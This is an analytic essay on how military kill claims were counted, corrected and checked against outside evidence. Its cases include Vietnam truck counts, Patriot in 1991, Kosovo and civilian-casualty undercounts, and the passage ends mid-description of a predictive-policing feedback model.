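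Gunships also fired at standard American trucks in a test at Bien Hoa, an air base in South Vietnam. Near misses did little beyond flattening tires. Direct hits that caused no fire or explosion failed to destroy the trucks, and some did only minor damage that mechanics could easily repair. Accounts differ on whether the test prompted or confirmed the new rules, since Ballard dates it to May 12.

The gunships' main target on the trail was a Soviet truck, the ZIL-157, which may have withstood shells better or worse than the American ones. A truck carrying fuel would also burn more easily than one without it. The new rules allowed for that by still counting a truck that burned as destroyed. They may even have led to overcounting, since the test showed that a truck could burn for some time without being a total loss.

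Seventh Air Force then estimated what the season's figures would have been under the new rules, though it left the official total unchanged.

| 1970–71 season | As reported | Under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed by AC-130s | 10,112 | 4,595 |
| Damaged by AC-130s | 2,629 | 6,137 |
| Destroyed by all aircraft | 16,226 | About 10,700 |
| Damaged by all aircraft | 4,700 | About 8,200 |
| Destroyed or damaged by all aircraft | 20,926 | About 18,900 |

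The new rules cut the number of trucks counted as destroyed by gunships by more than half, but they lowered the combined total of destroyed and damaged trucks for all aircraft by only about a tenth. Most of the trucks had moved from the destroyed category to the damaged one. Ballard concludes that the revision changed the overall statistics very little, which is true of the combined total. But that total is a poor measure of success because it counts a burned-out truck the same as one with a few shell holes.

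An auditor at headquarters could have noticed from the crews' own reports that something had changed. In attacks on trucks during the 1969–70 season, crews reported about 22,000 secondary explosions and fires, or 2.2 for each truck they claimed to have destroyed or damaged. The next season they claimed twice as many trucks but reported only about 16,000 explosions and fires, or 0.8 per truck. The trucks may have been carrying less fuel and ammunition, but a likelier explanation is that the gunships' rules for claiming a truck no longer required anything to burn.

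The AC-130 crews, who accounted for 62 percent of the trucks reported destroyed that season, did not require a truck to explode or burn before counting it as a kill. Not everyone knew this. Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, insisted that the claimed trucks really were destroyed because only trucks that exploded or burned counted as kills, which may have been the practice in his own wing.

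Mechanics could repair a destroyed truck or reuse its parts, so even an accurate report of one did not mean that North Vietnam had lost a truck. One gunship pilot recalled an aerial photograph, taken less than an hour after an attack, that showed someone already changing a damaged truck's tires. Leonard Sullivan, a senior Pentagon research official, suggested reading "destroyed or damaged" as "disabled," meaning out of action for some time. He argued that disabled trucks could burden the enemy more than destroyed ones, because the North Vietnamese needed spare trucks to cover for them. This count is reasonable if the report also estimates how long the trucks are out of action, which might be an hour for a flat tire and a month for a ruined engine.

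### Commando Bolt's unseen results

Gunship crews could usually see the trucks they were shooting at, but in Commando Bolt, jets bombed the place where a computer expected a convoy to be, often through cloud. From October 1970 through April 1971, crews reported that 2,586 strikes on moving trucks destroyed 338 trucks and caused 1,460 secondary explosions and fires. From July 1970 through March 1971, weather completely hid the results of nearly 40 percent of the strikes on trucks.

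Analysts at Task Force Alpha and Seventh Air Force had no measure of the results except the crews' reports, which they considered conservative. Their view is understandable if weather hid 40 percent of the 2,586 strikes, because all 338 claims then came from the roughly 1,550 strikes that crews could see. If those claims were all correct and the hidden strikes did equally well, the true total was about 560. However, General Slay doubted that anyone could prove even one of the claims.

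There were physical reasons to doubt the claims. The Air Force jets in Commando Bolt dropped small cluster bomblets, and Nalty notes that their fragments were too light to do much damage except to radiators, tires and gasoline tanks. Navy and Marine Corps jets used 500-pound bombs that could demolish a truck, but only with a nearly direct hit. The method also depended on sensors being accurately placed and trucks keeping a steady speed. Colonel Thomas Mathews, one of the last commanders of Task Force Alpha, concluded that the chance of putting bombs close enough to kill was "extremely small."

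The crews and the control center also disagreed about how high the jets should fly. Air Force F-4s released their bombs from 15,000 feet, and their wing asked to go up to 17,000, saying that flying higher reduced accuracy little or not at all. Task Force Alpha objected that flying higher reduced both accuracy and the damage that crews could observe. If the center was right, reported kills would fall with altitude for both reasons, and analysts could not tell from the reports alone how much each contributed.

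A comparison from the 1969–70 season is also hard to interpret. Some Commando Bolt teams included a forward air controller and an observer who looked for the convoy through a night-vision scope before propeller planes attacked. Seventh Air Force credited these teams with 164 trucks destroyed in 378 sorties, or 0.43 per sortie. It credited the jets, which relied on radio navigation or radar, with 888 trucks destroyed or damaged in 1,848 attacks, or 0.48 per attack. The difference may come from counting damaged trucks for the jets, since it would be surprising if crews who could not see the trucks had done better than those who could.

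### When an explosion is evidence

Secondary explosions seem to be better evidence than a crew's opinion that it hit a truck. But Nalty writes that even on a clear night, the crew of a fast jet might find it hard to tell which explosion came first or was larger. A delayed-action bomb that goes off after the others can look or sound like burning ammunition.

Task Force Alpha tried to solve this problem during Project Island Tree, a series of B-52 attacks on the suspected camps of North Vietnamese troops between late 1971 and May 1972. It listened to the camps through microphones that operators could switch on from Thailand. Recordings of earlier strikes had shown that secondary explosions were louder and longer than the bursts of cluster bomblets, which had a higher pitch. In practice, the operators relied on waiting 20 to 40 minutes after a strike before switching on the microphones, so that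 all the delayed-action bombs would have gone off. This reduced the risk of counting a bomb as a secondary explosion, but the operators missed the earliest real ones.

The center counted 15,192 secondary explosions from attacks on 197 targets and called the project one of the most successful operations of the campaign. Slay was not convinced that the microphones were picking up anything except delayed-action bombs. A North Vietnamese soldier who survived one of the strikes later told interrogators that he had seen five bodies and five or six wounded men. The only later explosions he remembered seemed to be delayed bombs, and his group carried nothing that would have exploded. This is only one account of one strike, but it shows that a strike can kill soldiers without causing a secondary explosion. The purpose of the project was to hit troops, but even a perfect count of secondary explosions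 would have measured the destruction of ammunition and fuel.

Analysts also estimated the tons of supplies destroyed from the number of secondary explosions and fires. For most of the 1969–70 season they counted each one as 750 pounds. On March 24, 1970, they raised this to 1,000 pounds because intelligence suggested that the enemy was storing more in each place than they had thought. The new figure may have been more accurate, but nobody had weighed the supplies that burned. An auditor needs the number of explosions and fires as well as the tonnage, to distinguish a change in the conversion from a change in the results.

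### The B-57G's rising score

The B-57G was an old jet bomber that the Air Force had rebuilt to find and attack trucks at night with its own sensors. In a 90-day combat evaluation, its crews reported destroying or damaging about 0.72 trucks per sortie. In the next two months they reported 2.0 per sortie. By the end of the 1970–71 season they had claimed 1,931 trucks in 840 sorties that attacked trucks, or 2.3 per sortie. Nalty gives a total of 2,103 trucks.

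The crews may well have improved with practice. They reported many more secondary fires and explosions after the evaluation, as expected if they were hitting more loaded trucks. But traffic gets heavier as a dry season goes on, which alone could have raised the score. The rate of 2.3 also excludes sorties that attacked no trucks, so it is comparable to the earlier figures only if they exclude those sorties too.

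Fewer than 100 of the trucks were recorded as damaged. The Air Force thought this made the results more impressive, and it could be right, because the aircraft carried incendiary bombs and large laser-guided ones. But near misses should leave some trucks damaged, so a record with almost none might also mean that crews were counting every apparent hit as a kill. To test this, an auditor could check how many of the claims came with a reported fire.

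Nalty's assessment of the aircraft is much less favorable than its score. Its radar could not track convoys from far enough away, and after the season technicians removed the sets and sent them back to the United States for modification. He attributes most of whatever success it had to the laser-guided bombs, which F-4s also carried. A high score per sortie was therefore not evidence that the bomber's own system for finding trucks worked well.

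### Correcting an inflated count

If an auditor knows how often crews mistake a miss for a kill, some arithmetic can correct the count. In an invented example, crews make 1,000 strikes, each on a single truck, and claim 360 kills. Tests have shown that they count 90 percent of the trucks they really destroy. They also claim a kill after 30 percent of their misses. If *p* is the true share of strikes that destroy a truck, the share claimed will be 0.90*p* + 0.30(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 0.36 gives

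*p* = (0.36 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.10.

The crews destroyed 100 trucks and counted 90 of them. The other 270 claims came from the 900 misses. In general, the share of strikes that are true kills is *p* = (*c* − *m*) / (*t* − *m*), where *c* is the share of strikes claimed as kills, *t* is the share of true kills that crews count, and *m* is the share of misses that they count.

The answer depends heavily on *m*, the share of misses that crews count as kills. The next table changes only *m* and keeps the 360 claims and the 90 percent fixed.

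| Misses counted as kills | Trucks really destroyed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 325 |
| 20% | 229 |
| 25% | 169 |
| 30% | 100 |
| 35% | 18 |

An error in *t* matters less here. If crews counted only 70 percent of their true kills, the estimate would rise from 100 to 150. If *m* comes out higher than the share of strikes claimed, the formula gives a negative number of kills, a sign that the test conditions differed from those of the real strikes.

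A small test will not measure *m* precisely enough. Suppose crews make 100 known misses on a test range and claim 30 of them as kills. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 40 percent, so the number of trucks destroyed could be anywhere from zero to about 220. Narrowing *m* to within three percentage points takes about 900 known misses, and the estimate would still range from about 50 to 140 trucks.

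The same formula can reconcile the two opinions of Commando Bolt. Its crews claimed about 13 kills for every 100 strikes. For simplicity, this example assumes that no strike destroyed more than one truck and that crews noticed half of the trucks they destroyed. If they never mistook a miss for a kill, they would have destroyed about 680 trucks, twice as many as they claimed. If they claimed a kill after 10 percent of their misses, they would have destroyed about 200, and at 13 percent, almost none. The analysts who called the reports conservative were thinking of kills that crews could not see, while Slay doubted the kills that crews thought they saw. Nobody had measured how often crews mistook a miss for a kill.

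The test at Bien Hoa could not fill this gap because it measured what a shell does to a truck, and the formula depends on how well a crew can tell a hit from a miss at night. The Air Force tried to check that for the AC-130s by recording the pictures from their television cameras and infrared sensors. According to Nalty, interpreters could verify no more than half of the hits that crews reported. The rest were not necessarily misses, because fires and explosions blinded the equipment, which may have made the best attacks the hardest to verify.

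### Patriot's shrinking success rate in 1991

Twenty years later the U.S. Army had a similar problem with Patriot, which it used against Iraqi Scud missiles in the Gulf War. On February 15, 1991, during the war, President George H. W. Bush told factory workers at Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, that Patriot had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. An Army general later explained to Congress that "intercepted" meant only that the paths of the two missiles had crossed. After the war the Army claimed success in about 80 percent of engagements over Saudi Arabia and 50 percent over Israel. In April 1992 it lowered these figures to about 70 and 40 percent.

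That September, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) reviewed the evidence. It found the strongest evidence that a warhead had been destroyed in only about 9 percent of engagements. Such evidence included Scud wreckage with Patriot fragments in it and radar signs of debris just after a Patriot exploded. The Army had high confidence that Patriots had destroyed warheads in about 25 percent of engagements, but in most of those the data showed only that a Patriot had come close. A Patriot's fuze could set it off too far from a Scud to destroy it, and the system would still record a kill.

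The 9 percent is the share of Patriot engagements with good evidence of success, though it is sometimes misquoted as the system's success rate. Most of the other engagements belong in a separate category, "unknown." The review concluded that the data needed for a firm answer did not exist.

Theodore Postol and George Lewis, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked for other evidence in news video of the engagements. The video showed many Patriots exploding well away from their targets, and Scud warheads that went on to explode on the ground. They saw no clear case of a destroyed warhead and argued that the success rate was probably below 10 percent and possibly zero.

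Raytheon and other critics replied that ordinary video was too slow to judge an interception. At 30 frames a second, a missile falling at two kilometers a second moves about 67 meters between frames, too far for the video to show whether a Patriot passed close enough to kill it. Postol and Lewis answered that many misses were much larger than that, and that the glow of a Patriot's explosion lasted long enough to compare its position with the Scud's. A panel of physicists working under the American Physical Society later judged the video method sound.

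The video is strong evidence against the Army's high figures, because a wide miss or an explosion on the ground is easy to see. It is weaker evidence for a rate of exactly zero, because it did not cover every engagement and a Patriot could have damaged a warhead in a way that no camera would show. The system's own record was less useful than the video. If a battery records a kill whenever a Patriot explodes near a Scud, it will count nearly all of the hits and many of the misses. This makes *t* and *m* close together in the formula, so a small error in either greatly changes the answer.

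### What to record for each claim

Seventh Air Force could estimate the effect of its new rules because the gunship reports separated trucks that had burned or exploded from those that had only been hit. Once a crew reduces its observations to the word "destroyed," nobody can recount them later. For every strike, including those that produced no claim, an auditor should ask for these records:

| Record | What the auditor can check with it |
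|---|---|
| Time, place, altitude and weapon | Whether two crews claimed the same truck, and whether the weapon could have destroyed it |
| What the observer saw, for how long and through what instrument | Whether the claim still stands under a different rule |
| The rule in force and who approved it | Whether two units or two months used the same definition |
| The original tape, photograph or sensor recording | Whether a second person, who doesn't know what the crew claimed, reaches the same result |
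| Cloud, smoke or equipment faults that blocked the view | Whether "no damage seen" means a miss or no view |
| Later changes to the claim, with the first version kept | Who changed the result and why |

Each target then goes into one of five categories: destroyed, disabled, undamaged, not a real target, or unknown. Crews should be able to answer "unknown" routinely and without penalty. One special operations commander complained during the 1970–71 season that forward air controllers were telling commanders what they wanted to hear, and a form with no box for "unknown" makes such reporting more likely. Headquarters should publish the number of unknowns beside the number of kills, and should not quietly count unknowns as misses or assume that they succeeded as often as the strikes whose results it could see.

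An auditor who can't check every claim should start with the largest. In attacks on truck parks and storage areas during that season, 88 sorties accounted for two-thirds of all reported secondary explosions, or more than 200 each. An observer in a moving aircraft probably can't count 200 explosions, so many of these figures were likely estimates. A small random sample of sorties would probably have included none of the 88. Checking all 88 and a random sample of the rest would have tested most of the reported total with a small part of the work needed to check every sortie.

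## Comparing the claims with outside evidence

Crews' reports, cockpit tapes and counting rules all came from the side that dropped the bombs. Other evidence of North Vietnam's losses included the trucks it ordered from its allies and the trucks still in its depots. Analysts can check a claimed total against this evidence as long as it doesn't share the errors of the original count.

### Claims, imports and the size of the fleet

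Seventh Air Force claimed about 36,000 trucks destroyed or damaged over the three dry seasons from 1968 to 1971. According to Nalty, North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 through 1970. If every claimed truck had been a permanent loss, North Vietnam would have ended up with at least 18,000 fewer trucks than it started with.

North Vietnam probably did not have as many trucks to lose as the crews claimed. Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts that in April 1971 the staff of a Senate subcommittee noted that the latest annual total of claims greatly exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the embassy estimated the fleet at one moment, while crews added up claims over months. During that time, mechanics could repair a damaged truck before another crew hit it, and new trucks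 kept arriving.

A better check is whether the number of trucks at the end of a season equals the number at the start, plus imports, minus losses. For the campaign that began in November 1971, Seventh Air Force estimated that North Vietnam had at least 18,000 to 20,000 trucks, nearly 10,000 of them in storage. Crews had reported 16,226 trucks destroyed in the previous dry season. If all of those were permanently lost and North Vietnam had received 6,000 new ones in the meantime, it must have started that season with 28,000 to 30,000. Even with 12,000 new trucks, it would have needed at least 22,000 at the start. Either the embassy's estimate was far too low or many of the trucks reported destroyed were still in the fleet.

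The sensor data also implied a lower figure. During the 1970–71 season, the sensors detected about 4,500 more trucks entering Laos than returning. Analysts added a guess of 1,500 for trucks the sensors had missed or that were already in Laos, and concluded that North Vietnam had to replace about 6,000. For all 16,226 reported kills to be permanent losses, the sensors would have had to miss nearly three-quarters of the trucks that entered and never returned. For the roughly 10,700 kills that remained under the stricter rules of May 1971, they would have had to miss a little over half, which is more plausible because the Air Force had found only part of the road network.

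Photographs of wrecks gave by far the lowest figure. During six months of the 1969–70 campaign, the reconnaissance wing received requests to photograph the sites of 4,747 claimed truck kills. Interpreters confirmed 171, less than 4 percent. That figure is a minimum because of wrong coordinates and hidden wrecks, but even allowing for these, the wing's commander thought his aircraft should have confirmed far more.

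### The 30 and 75 percent discounts

Officials who distrusted the totals often just reduced them. The Senate staff wrote that most American officials did not take the figures seriously and that even Air Force officers generally cut them by about 30 percent. The Central Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency used a formula that cut them by 75 percent, which Air & Space Forces Magazine calls arbitrary.

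The CIA also cited reports from agents among the enemy that the bombing only occasionally inconvenienced Communist forces in the South. These reports are better evidence about the outcome of the campaign than about the number of trucks destroyed, because an agent in a unit near Saigon might know whether ammunition was short but could not count burned trucks in Laos.

| Dry season | Trucks reported destroyed or damaged | Less 30% | Less 75% |
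|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

Applying either discount leaves the rise over the three seasons unchanged, at more than threefold. If looser rules for gunship kills caused part of that rise, the corrected figures still include that part. A fixed discount also applies equally to claims from a gunship crew watching a truck on a screen and a jet crew bombing through cloud.

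Even if crews' error rates stay the same, the right discount depends on how often their strikes succeed. The crews in the earlier example, who counted 90 percent of their kills and 30 percent of their misses as kills, destroyed 100 trucks in 1,000 strikes and claimed 360, so the right discount was 72 percent. If a better gun let them destroy 500 trucks in as many strikes, they would claim 600, and the right discount would be only 17 percent. An analyst who still took off 75 percent would credit them with 150 kills and miss most of the improvement.

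Measuring the right discount requires checking a sample of claims against better evidence and repeating the check when weapons or rules change. The Air Force did this in Korea in 1951, when analysts compared pilots' claims of cuts in railroad tracks with photographs. Pilots claimed 320 cuts for every 100 that the photographs confirmed, a discount of about 69 percent, although crews may have repaired some cuts before the photographs were taken.

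Nobody could do the same for trucks attacked at night, because pilots in Korea rarely knew exactly where they had bombed. In October 1951 night crews claimed 6,761 trucks destroyed, although a new rule required them to see a truck burn or explode before claiming it. That spring the United Nations Command had estimated the total Chinese truck fleet at about 6,000. The discount for railroad cuts could not correct these claims, because pilots make different mistakes at night than in daylight.

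### The CIA's answer to Kissinger

In October 1970 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, asked the CIA how much the bombing and ground raids in southern Laos had destroyed. Its analysts replied in *Logistics Impact of Interdiction Operations in South Laos* (1970, released in 2024). They judged that losses during that year's rainy season were small but declined to give a total for the air attacks. They wrote that pilots' reports were almost bound to have wide margins of error, and that the methods for converting those reports into tons of lost supplies relied on "questionable, though necessarily arbitrary" assumptions and gave results that conflicted with other intelligence.

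The analysts also noticed that two of Seventh Air Force's own measures had moved in opposite directions. Compared with the rainy season of 1969, reported truck losses had risen by about 25 percent, while secondary explosions and fires had fallen by 25 percent. Explosions and fires per reported truck loss had therefore dropped by 40 percent. Explosions and fires usually accounted for most of the estimated supply losses, so a headquarters could have reported either a better or a worse season from the same records.

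This disagreement was a good reason to examine how crews were counting trucks, but it does not prove that they were overcounting. Truck traffic had been unusually light in 1969, and many of the explosions came from storage areas, not trucks. Tactical aircraft had also flown half as many attack sorties as before, and B-52s more than twice as many. Figures from two rainy seasons also cannot be used to test the much larger dry-season totals. The disagreement appeared again, on a larger scale, in the dry season that followed.

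The CIA had better evidence for its conclusion that losses were small. Reports from some of the main North Vietnamese supply stations on the trail put traffic at 22 tons a day in June and 7 in July. Bombers cannot destroy more cargo on the road than the enemy is moving, regardless of how many fires their crews see. Bombers could also have hit stored supplies, so the traffic figures set an upper limit only on losses in transit.

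The memorandum also gives 24 "effective" truck losses a day for the previous dry season. Over six months that would be about 4,300 trucks, compared with the 10,000 that Seventh Air Force reported. If the two counts covered about the same months, the CIA discounted the Air Force's figure for that season by nearly 60 percent, not 75.

### The case for the bombing

Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian, made the best case for the truck figures. He found "a rough correspondence" between the number of trucks North Vietnam imported and the number the Air Force claimed to have destroyed. As Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes him, Mark thought this showed that the claims were not absurd and so were a reasonable basis for discussion, though it did not prove them.

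Mark and the Senate staff reached different conclusions partly because Mark compared imports only with trucks reported as destroyed, while the totals of 10,000 and 20,000 also include damaged trucks. In the 1969–70 campaign, crews reported 6,428 trucks destroyed, not far above the annual imports of just under 6,000. Accepting Mark's comparison therefore doesn't require accepting the total of 20,000.

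The magazine adds that the CIA's information was not always accurate and that congressional staff may have had political motives, though such motives would not affect the arithmetic. It concludes that operations officers tended to claim too much and intelligence officers to validate too little. The point about intelligence officers is stronger than the one about motives, since a photo interpreter could not confirm a kill if the enemy had already removed the truck.

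Nalty doubts that imports can settle the matter. In 1971 North Vietnam ordered as many trucks from the Soviet Union alone as it had from all its suppliers in 1970. It may have been replacing heavy losses, but it was also preparing for the invasion of 1972. Four-fifths of the Soviet trucks arrived at least six weeks before the attack, and Nalty thinks they were more likely meant to cover losses in the coming fighting. North Vietnam's imports of all kinds nearly tripled that year, far more than it needed to replace its losses on the trail.

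Trucks also wear out. In Korea, American ordnance officers estimated that a Chinese fleet of 6,000 trucks would lose 120 a day even if nobody attacked it. Conditions in Laos were different, but trucks driven at night on cratered roads must have broken down often. North Vietnam would have needed to import some trucks even without the bombing, so a match between imports and claimed kills could be partly a coincidence.

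Colonel Herman Gilster, an operations analyst at Seventh Air Force and later at Pacific Air Forces, defended the campaign by arguing that the flow of supplies through Laos peaked in 1969–70 and then fell sharply. The official estimates do show this decline, from nearly 21,000 tons of cargo leaving Laos by the end of June 1970 to about 9,500 tons by the end of the following June and 5,024 tons in the last campaign, which the invasion cut short. Gilster suggested that North Vietnam may have invaded because its stocks in the South would soon be too low to fight with. He also thought the bombing might have disrupted distribution so badly that supplies failed to reach the decisive battles.

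This argument is weak because inflated kill claims, or a shift to roads without sensors, would have lowered the same estimates. Gilster's reading of the invasion is possible, but the Air Force had also taken low enemy activity in 1970 and 1971 as a sign that the bombing was working. If a quiet year and a major offensive both count as signs of success, neither can test whether the bombing worked. After the 1970–71 season, Seventh Air Force had made the clearer prediction that the enemy's attacks would be seriously limited in size and duration. But the invasion was North Vietnam's largest effort of the war up to then, and the fighting lasted through the summer.

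General Momyer, who commanded Seventh Air Force until mid-1968, believed the bombing had put a ceiling on the war by limiting how many troops North Vietnam could support in the South. He admitted it had not broken the enemy's will, but thought it might have if the United States had also closed the ports and cut the rail line to China. Thomas Thayer, whose collection of Pentagon analyses covered the earlier bombing, agreed there was probably a ceiling, "but it was pretty high." The argument for a ceiling does not depend on the truck count, because having to hide, repair roads and travel at night could have limited the flow of supplies even if crews destroyed only a quarter of the trucks they claimed.

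The ceiling's height depends on how much cargo got through, and people with access to the same intelligence gave very different estimates of that amount. Major General George Keegan was Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968 and 1969.

| Source of the estimate | Period | Share of cargo that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Seventh Air Force | October 1970 to April 1971 | About 12% |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Year ending October 1971 | About 25%, including stockpiles for later delivery |
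| Thayer | The campaign in general | More than two-thirds |
| Keegan | His two years in the post | 85 to 90% not impeded |

The bombing may have improved after Keegan left, and stored cargo counts as a success in the first row but not in the second. But these differences are unlikely to explain a range from 12 to 90 percent.

### When the outside evidence was wrong

While the CIA was criticizing the Air Force's figures, it was also making a serious mistake about another supply route. Chinese ships had been unloading arms at the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville for Communist troops in South Vietnam. In mid-1970 the CIA estimated that the port had received about 7,100 tons of weapons and ammunition between December 1966 and April 1969. The American military command in Saigon estimated 17,800 tons.

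The CIA then obtained more than 12,000 pages of shipping manifests and other records. In December 1970, two months after the memorandum to Kissinger, it began publishing revised figures. The new total was about 21,000 tons, which was three times the CIA's earlier estimate and higher than the military's.

The analysts had good reason to be cautious, since most of the informants were low-level and some had described arms shipments two years before there were any. But the analysts had also reasoned that the Ho Chi Minh Trail alone could carry almost enough to account for the weapons the enemy was using, which left little for the port to supply. If they overestimated how much the trail could carry, they would therefore underestimate how much came through the port.

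Officers in Saigon often treated a large number of reports as a sign that a shipment was real. This method is weak because ten informants can repeat one rumor. Their estimate was still only about 15 percent too low, perhaps because some of their sources were as good as they believed.

The CIA was right to reject poor reports, but rejecting them did not justify a low estimate. It could have given a wide range or called the quantity unknown. Similarly, the failure of photographs to confirm 4,576 truck kills does not by itself justify a low estimate of trucks destroyed. The CIA's mistake also does not make the Air Force's count more credible, because the CIA's criticism of how the Air Force calculated supply losses had nothing to do with the port.

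The manifests were better evidence because clerks wrote them to track cargo, not to persuade Americans. If historians can get access to similar North Vietnamese records of truck losses, those records would probably do more to settle the argument over the trail than any further study of American reports. Historians would need to check them too, since a unit might have overstated its losses to get more trucks.

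### What would have happened anyway

Measuring how many trucks a particular system helped to destroy requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, which even a perfect count of destroyed trucks would not provide. For example, the traffic reports that the control center radioed to crews in the spring of 1971 were credited with about 20 percent of all claims, but crews might have found many of those trucks by searching on their own.

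Suppose gunships using sensor reports destroy eight trucks per flight and would have destroyed seven without them. After 100 flights, the system gets credit for 800 trucks but has added only 100 to the total. If the reports draw gunships away from busier roads, the system could even reduce the number of trucks destroyed.

Comparing nights with reports to nights without them would be misleading, because the center had more to report when traffic was heavy, and heavy traffic is easier to find without help. It would be fairer to choose at random which gunships received reports each night and compare the two groups over several weeks. If both groups overcounted by the same proportion, the percentage difference between them would still be right. But crews told to expect a convoy may be quicker to claim one, so someone who didn't know which crews had received reports would also need to judge the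 gunships' recordings.

No one could run such an experiment on the whole campaign, but interruptions in the bombing were a partial substitute. From January 2 to 14, 1971, the threat of missiles kept B-52s away from the main roads near Ban Karai Pass. Smaller aircraft kept bombing, but the North Vietnamese moved large amounts of supplies through. They had done the same in late November, when the B-52s' escorts were away on a raid against North Vietnam. The same roads carried only a fraction of that traffic when B-52s attacked them daily.

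These surges are good evidence that the B-52s delayed traffic, but weaker evidence that the bombing reduced the total, because drivers could wait for a pause and then move everything at once. More supplies entered Laos in all of January than in the previous January, which suggests delay more than a lasting reduction. An auditor should therefore compare traffic over a period long enough to include the bombing, the pause and the recovery.

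### Counting wrecks in Kuwait and Kosovo

Claims were easier to check in the 1991 Gulf War, since a burned-out tank in a desert is easier to find than a truck in a jungle. Air & Space Forces Magazine explains that analysts wanted cockpit video or other imagery to support a pilot's report. Before the ground attack, Central Command still estimated that far more Iraqi tanks had been destroyed than CIA analysts could find in satellite images. Either count could be wrong, because a tank that had burned inside might look intact from space, and two pilots might claim the same tank.

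The Army's analysts also discounted pilots' claims. By the end of the air campaign they counted only a third of the tanks claimed by pilots of the A-10, a slow attack plane, and half of those claimed by pilots of two types of fast jet. In 1993 the House Armed Services Committee published a comparison based on photographs from U-2 reconnaissance planes. Even with the discounts, Central Command had estimated that aircraft destroyed 388 tanks in three Republican Guard divisions, but the photographs supported only 166.

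After the 1999 war in Kosovo, the published figures for Yugoslav losses differed even more.

| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armored personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon leaders, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Serb military, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO review, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

*Newsweek* accused the Air Force of suppressing a report that showed how little the bombing had hit. The former Air Force consultant who defended the campaign in Air & Space Forces Magazine replied that *Newsweek* had obtained only a working draft from the team that looked for wrecks. That team had visited more than 400 sites and found 26 tanks and self-propelled guns, all damaged beyond repair. *Newsweek*'s figure of 14 may count only the tanks among them.

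The team began work in early July, after the Serbs had withdrawn with about a hundred heavy tank transporters, so the 26 wrecks are a minimum. NATO's figure of 93 is the number of validated hits, whether or not the vehicle could be repaired. Both figures could be accurate if the Serbs hauled away most of the vehicles that NATO hit. But the 93 could also include unrecognized decoys and tanks that were back in service within a week. NATO's figure is good evidence that it hit many more vehicles than the Serbs admitted, but weaker evidence of how many the Serbs lost permanently.

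NATO's review also shows why applying the same discount to every type of target would not have worked. Its counts were lower than the Pentagon's June figures by 22 percent for tanks and self-propelled guns, 30 percent for armored carriers, and 14 percent for artillery and mortars.

### Deaths missing from the official count

Official counts often overstate destroyed targets and understate civilian deaths. If an aircraft bombs a house and its camera shows no one outside, the military may record no civilian harm even if civilians inside were killed. That record can go uncorrected for years unless relatives, journalists or investigators report the deaths and the military can match their account to one of its strikes.

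For *The Uncounted* (2017), a *New York Times Magazine* investigation, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq. They found that about one in five of the American-led coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. The areas they visited were not a random sample, so the rate elsewhere may have been lower, but a difference this large is hard to explain by the choice of areas alone. They used evidence that aerial video could not supply, such as interviews with survivors and neighbors.

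A coalition strike hit the home of Basim Razzo in Mosul in September 2015 and killed his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The coalition had posted a video of the attack online as the destruction of an Islamic State car-bomb factory. The mistake added a success to the count of targets destroyed and left four deaths out of the count of civilians killed. An auditor who confirms that a target was misidentified should correct both counts, and record civilian harm from a strike as unknown, not zero, until someone has looked for evidence on the ground.

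## Finding out whether the measure has drifted

An inaccurate count can still be useful for comparing seasons, but only while the ratio of claims to kills stays the same. For example, if crews always claim three trucks for each one they destroy, twice as many claims means twice as many trucks destroyed. An auditor therefore has to check whether the ratio has changed as well as how large it is.

### How a worse season can look better

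In the earlier example, crews made 1,000 strikes and destroyed 100 trucks. They counted 90 percent of their true kills and 30 percent of their misses as kills. The next season they destroyed 50 trucks but counted 40 percent of their misses as kills.

| | First season | Second season |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks really destroyed | 100 | 50 |
| True kills that crews count | 90 | 45 |
| Misses that crews count as kills | 270 of 900 | 380 of 950 |
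| Total claims | 360 | 425 |

Claims rise by 18 percent although real success has halved. An analyst who applied the correction formula with the old error rate of 30 percent would estimate 208 kills and report that success had doubled. Even if the error rate had stayed at 30 percent, claims would have fallen only to 330, because most claims came from misses.

### Five causes and their signs

A changed definition is usually the easiest cause to find. If headquarters lets crews count near misses, claims jump when the rule takes effect, but only in the units that use it. Related figures, such as fires per claimed truck, also change. The jump disappears when an auditor scores both seasons under one rule.

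The overall error rate can also rise because the mix of cases changes, even if every crew counts as it did before. Suppose gunship crews count 20 percent of their misses as kills, and jet crews bombing through cloud count 50 percent. The overall rate is 30 percent if the jets account for a third of all misses, and 40 percent if they account for two-thirds. An auditor can check for this by recalculating the second season's overall rate using the first season's mix.

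An adapting enemy might light fires beside the road or leave burned trucks where crews will attack them again. Crews then claim more than outside evidence, such as photographs of wrecks, supports, even though the rules and the crews haven't changed. The gap tends to appear first on the roads that aircraft attack most, because drivers there have had the most practice.

Pressure on the people who report is harder to detect because the paperwork looks normal. Claims may cluster just above a quota, and crews may mark fewer results "unknown." Claims may also rise after a new commander or goal arrives, rather than after a new weapon or heavier traffic. Another warning sign is that crews with a recording camera claim less than crews without one on the same roads.

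The loop itself can cause drift when planners send aircraft back to the roads where earlier flights reported success. Reports from those roads fill the record, and the other roads appear empty. Patrols on randomly chosen roads would then find more trucks than planners would expect from the record.

Any of these signs can appear alongside a real improvement, so finding one does not show that the whole increase is false.

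### Why a loop can run away

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved how far a loop of this kind can go. They modeled software that decides where to send police from records of past crime. Their simplest version has one officer, two areas and an urn of red and black balls, one color for each area. It repeats these steps every day:

1. Draw a ball at random, send the officer to the area of that color, and put the ball back.
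2. If the officer finds a crime there, add another ball of the same color.
3. If the officer finds nothing, add nothing.

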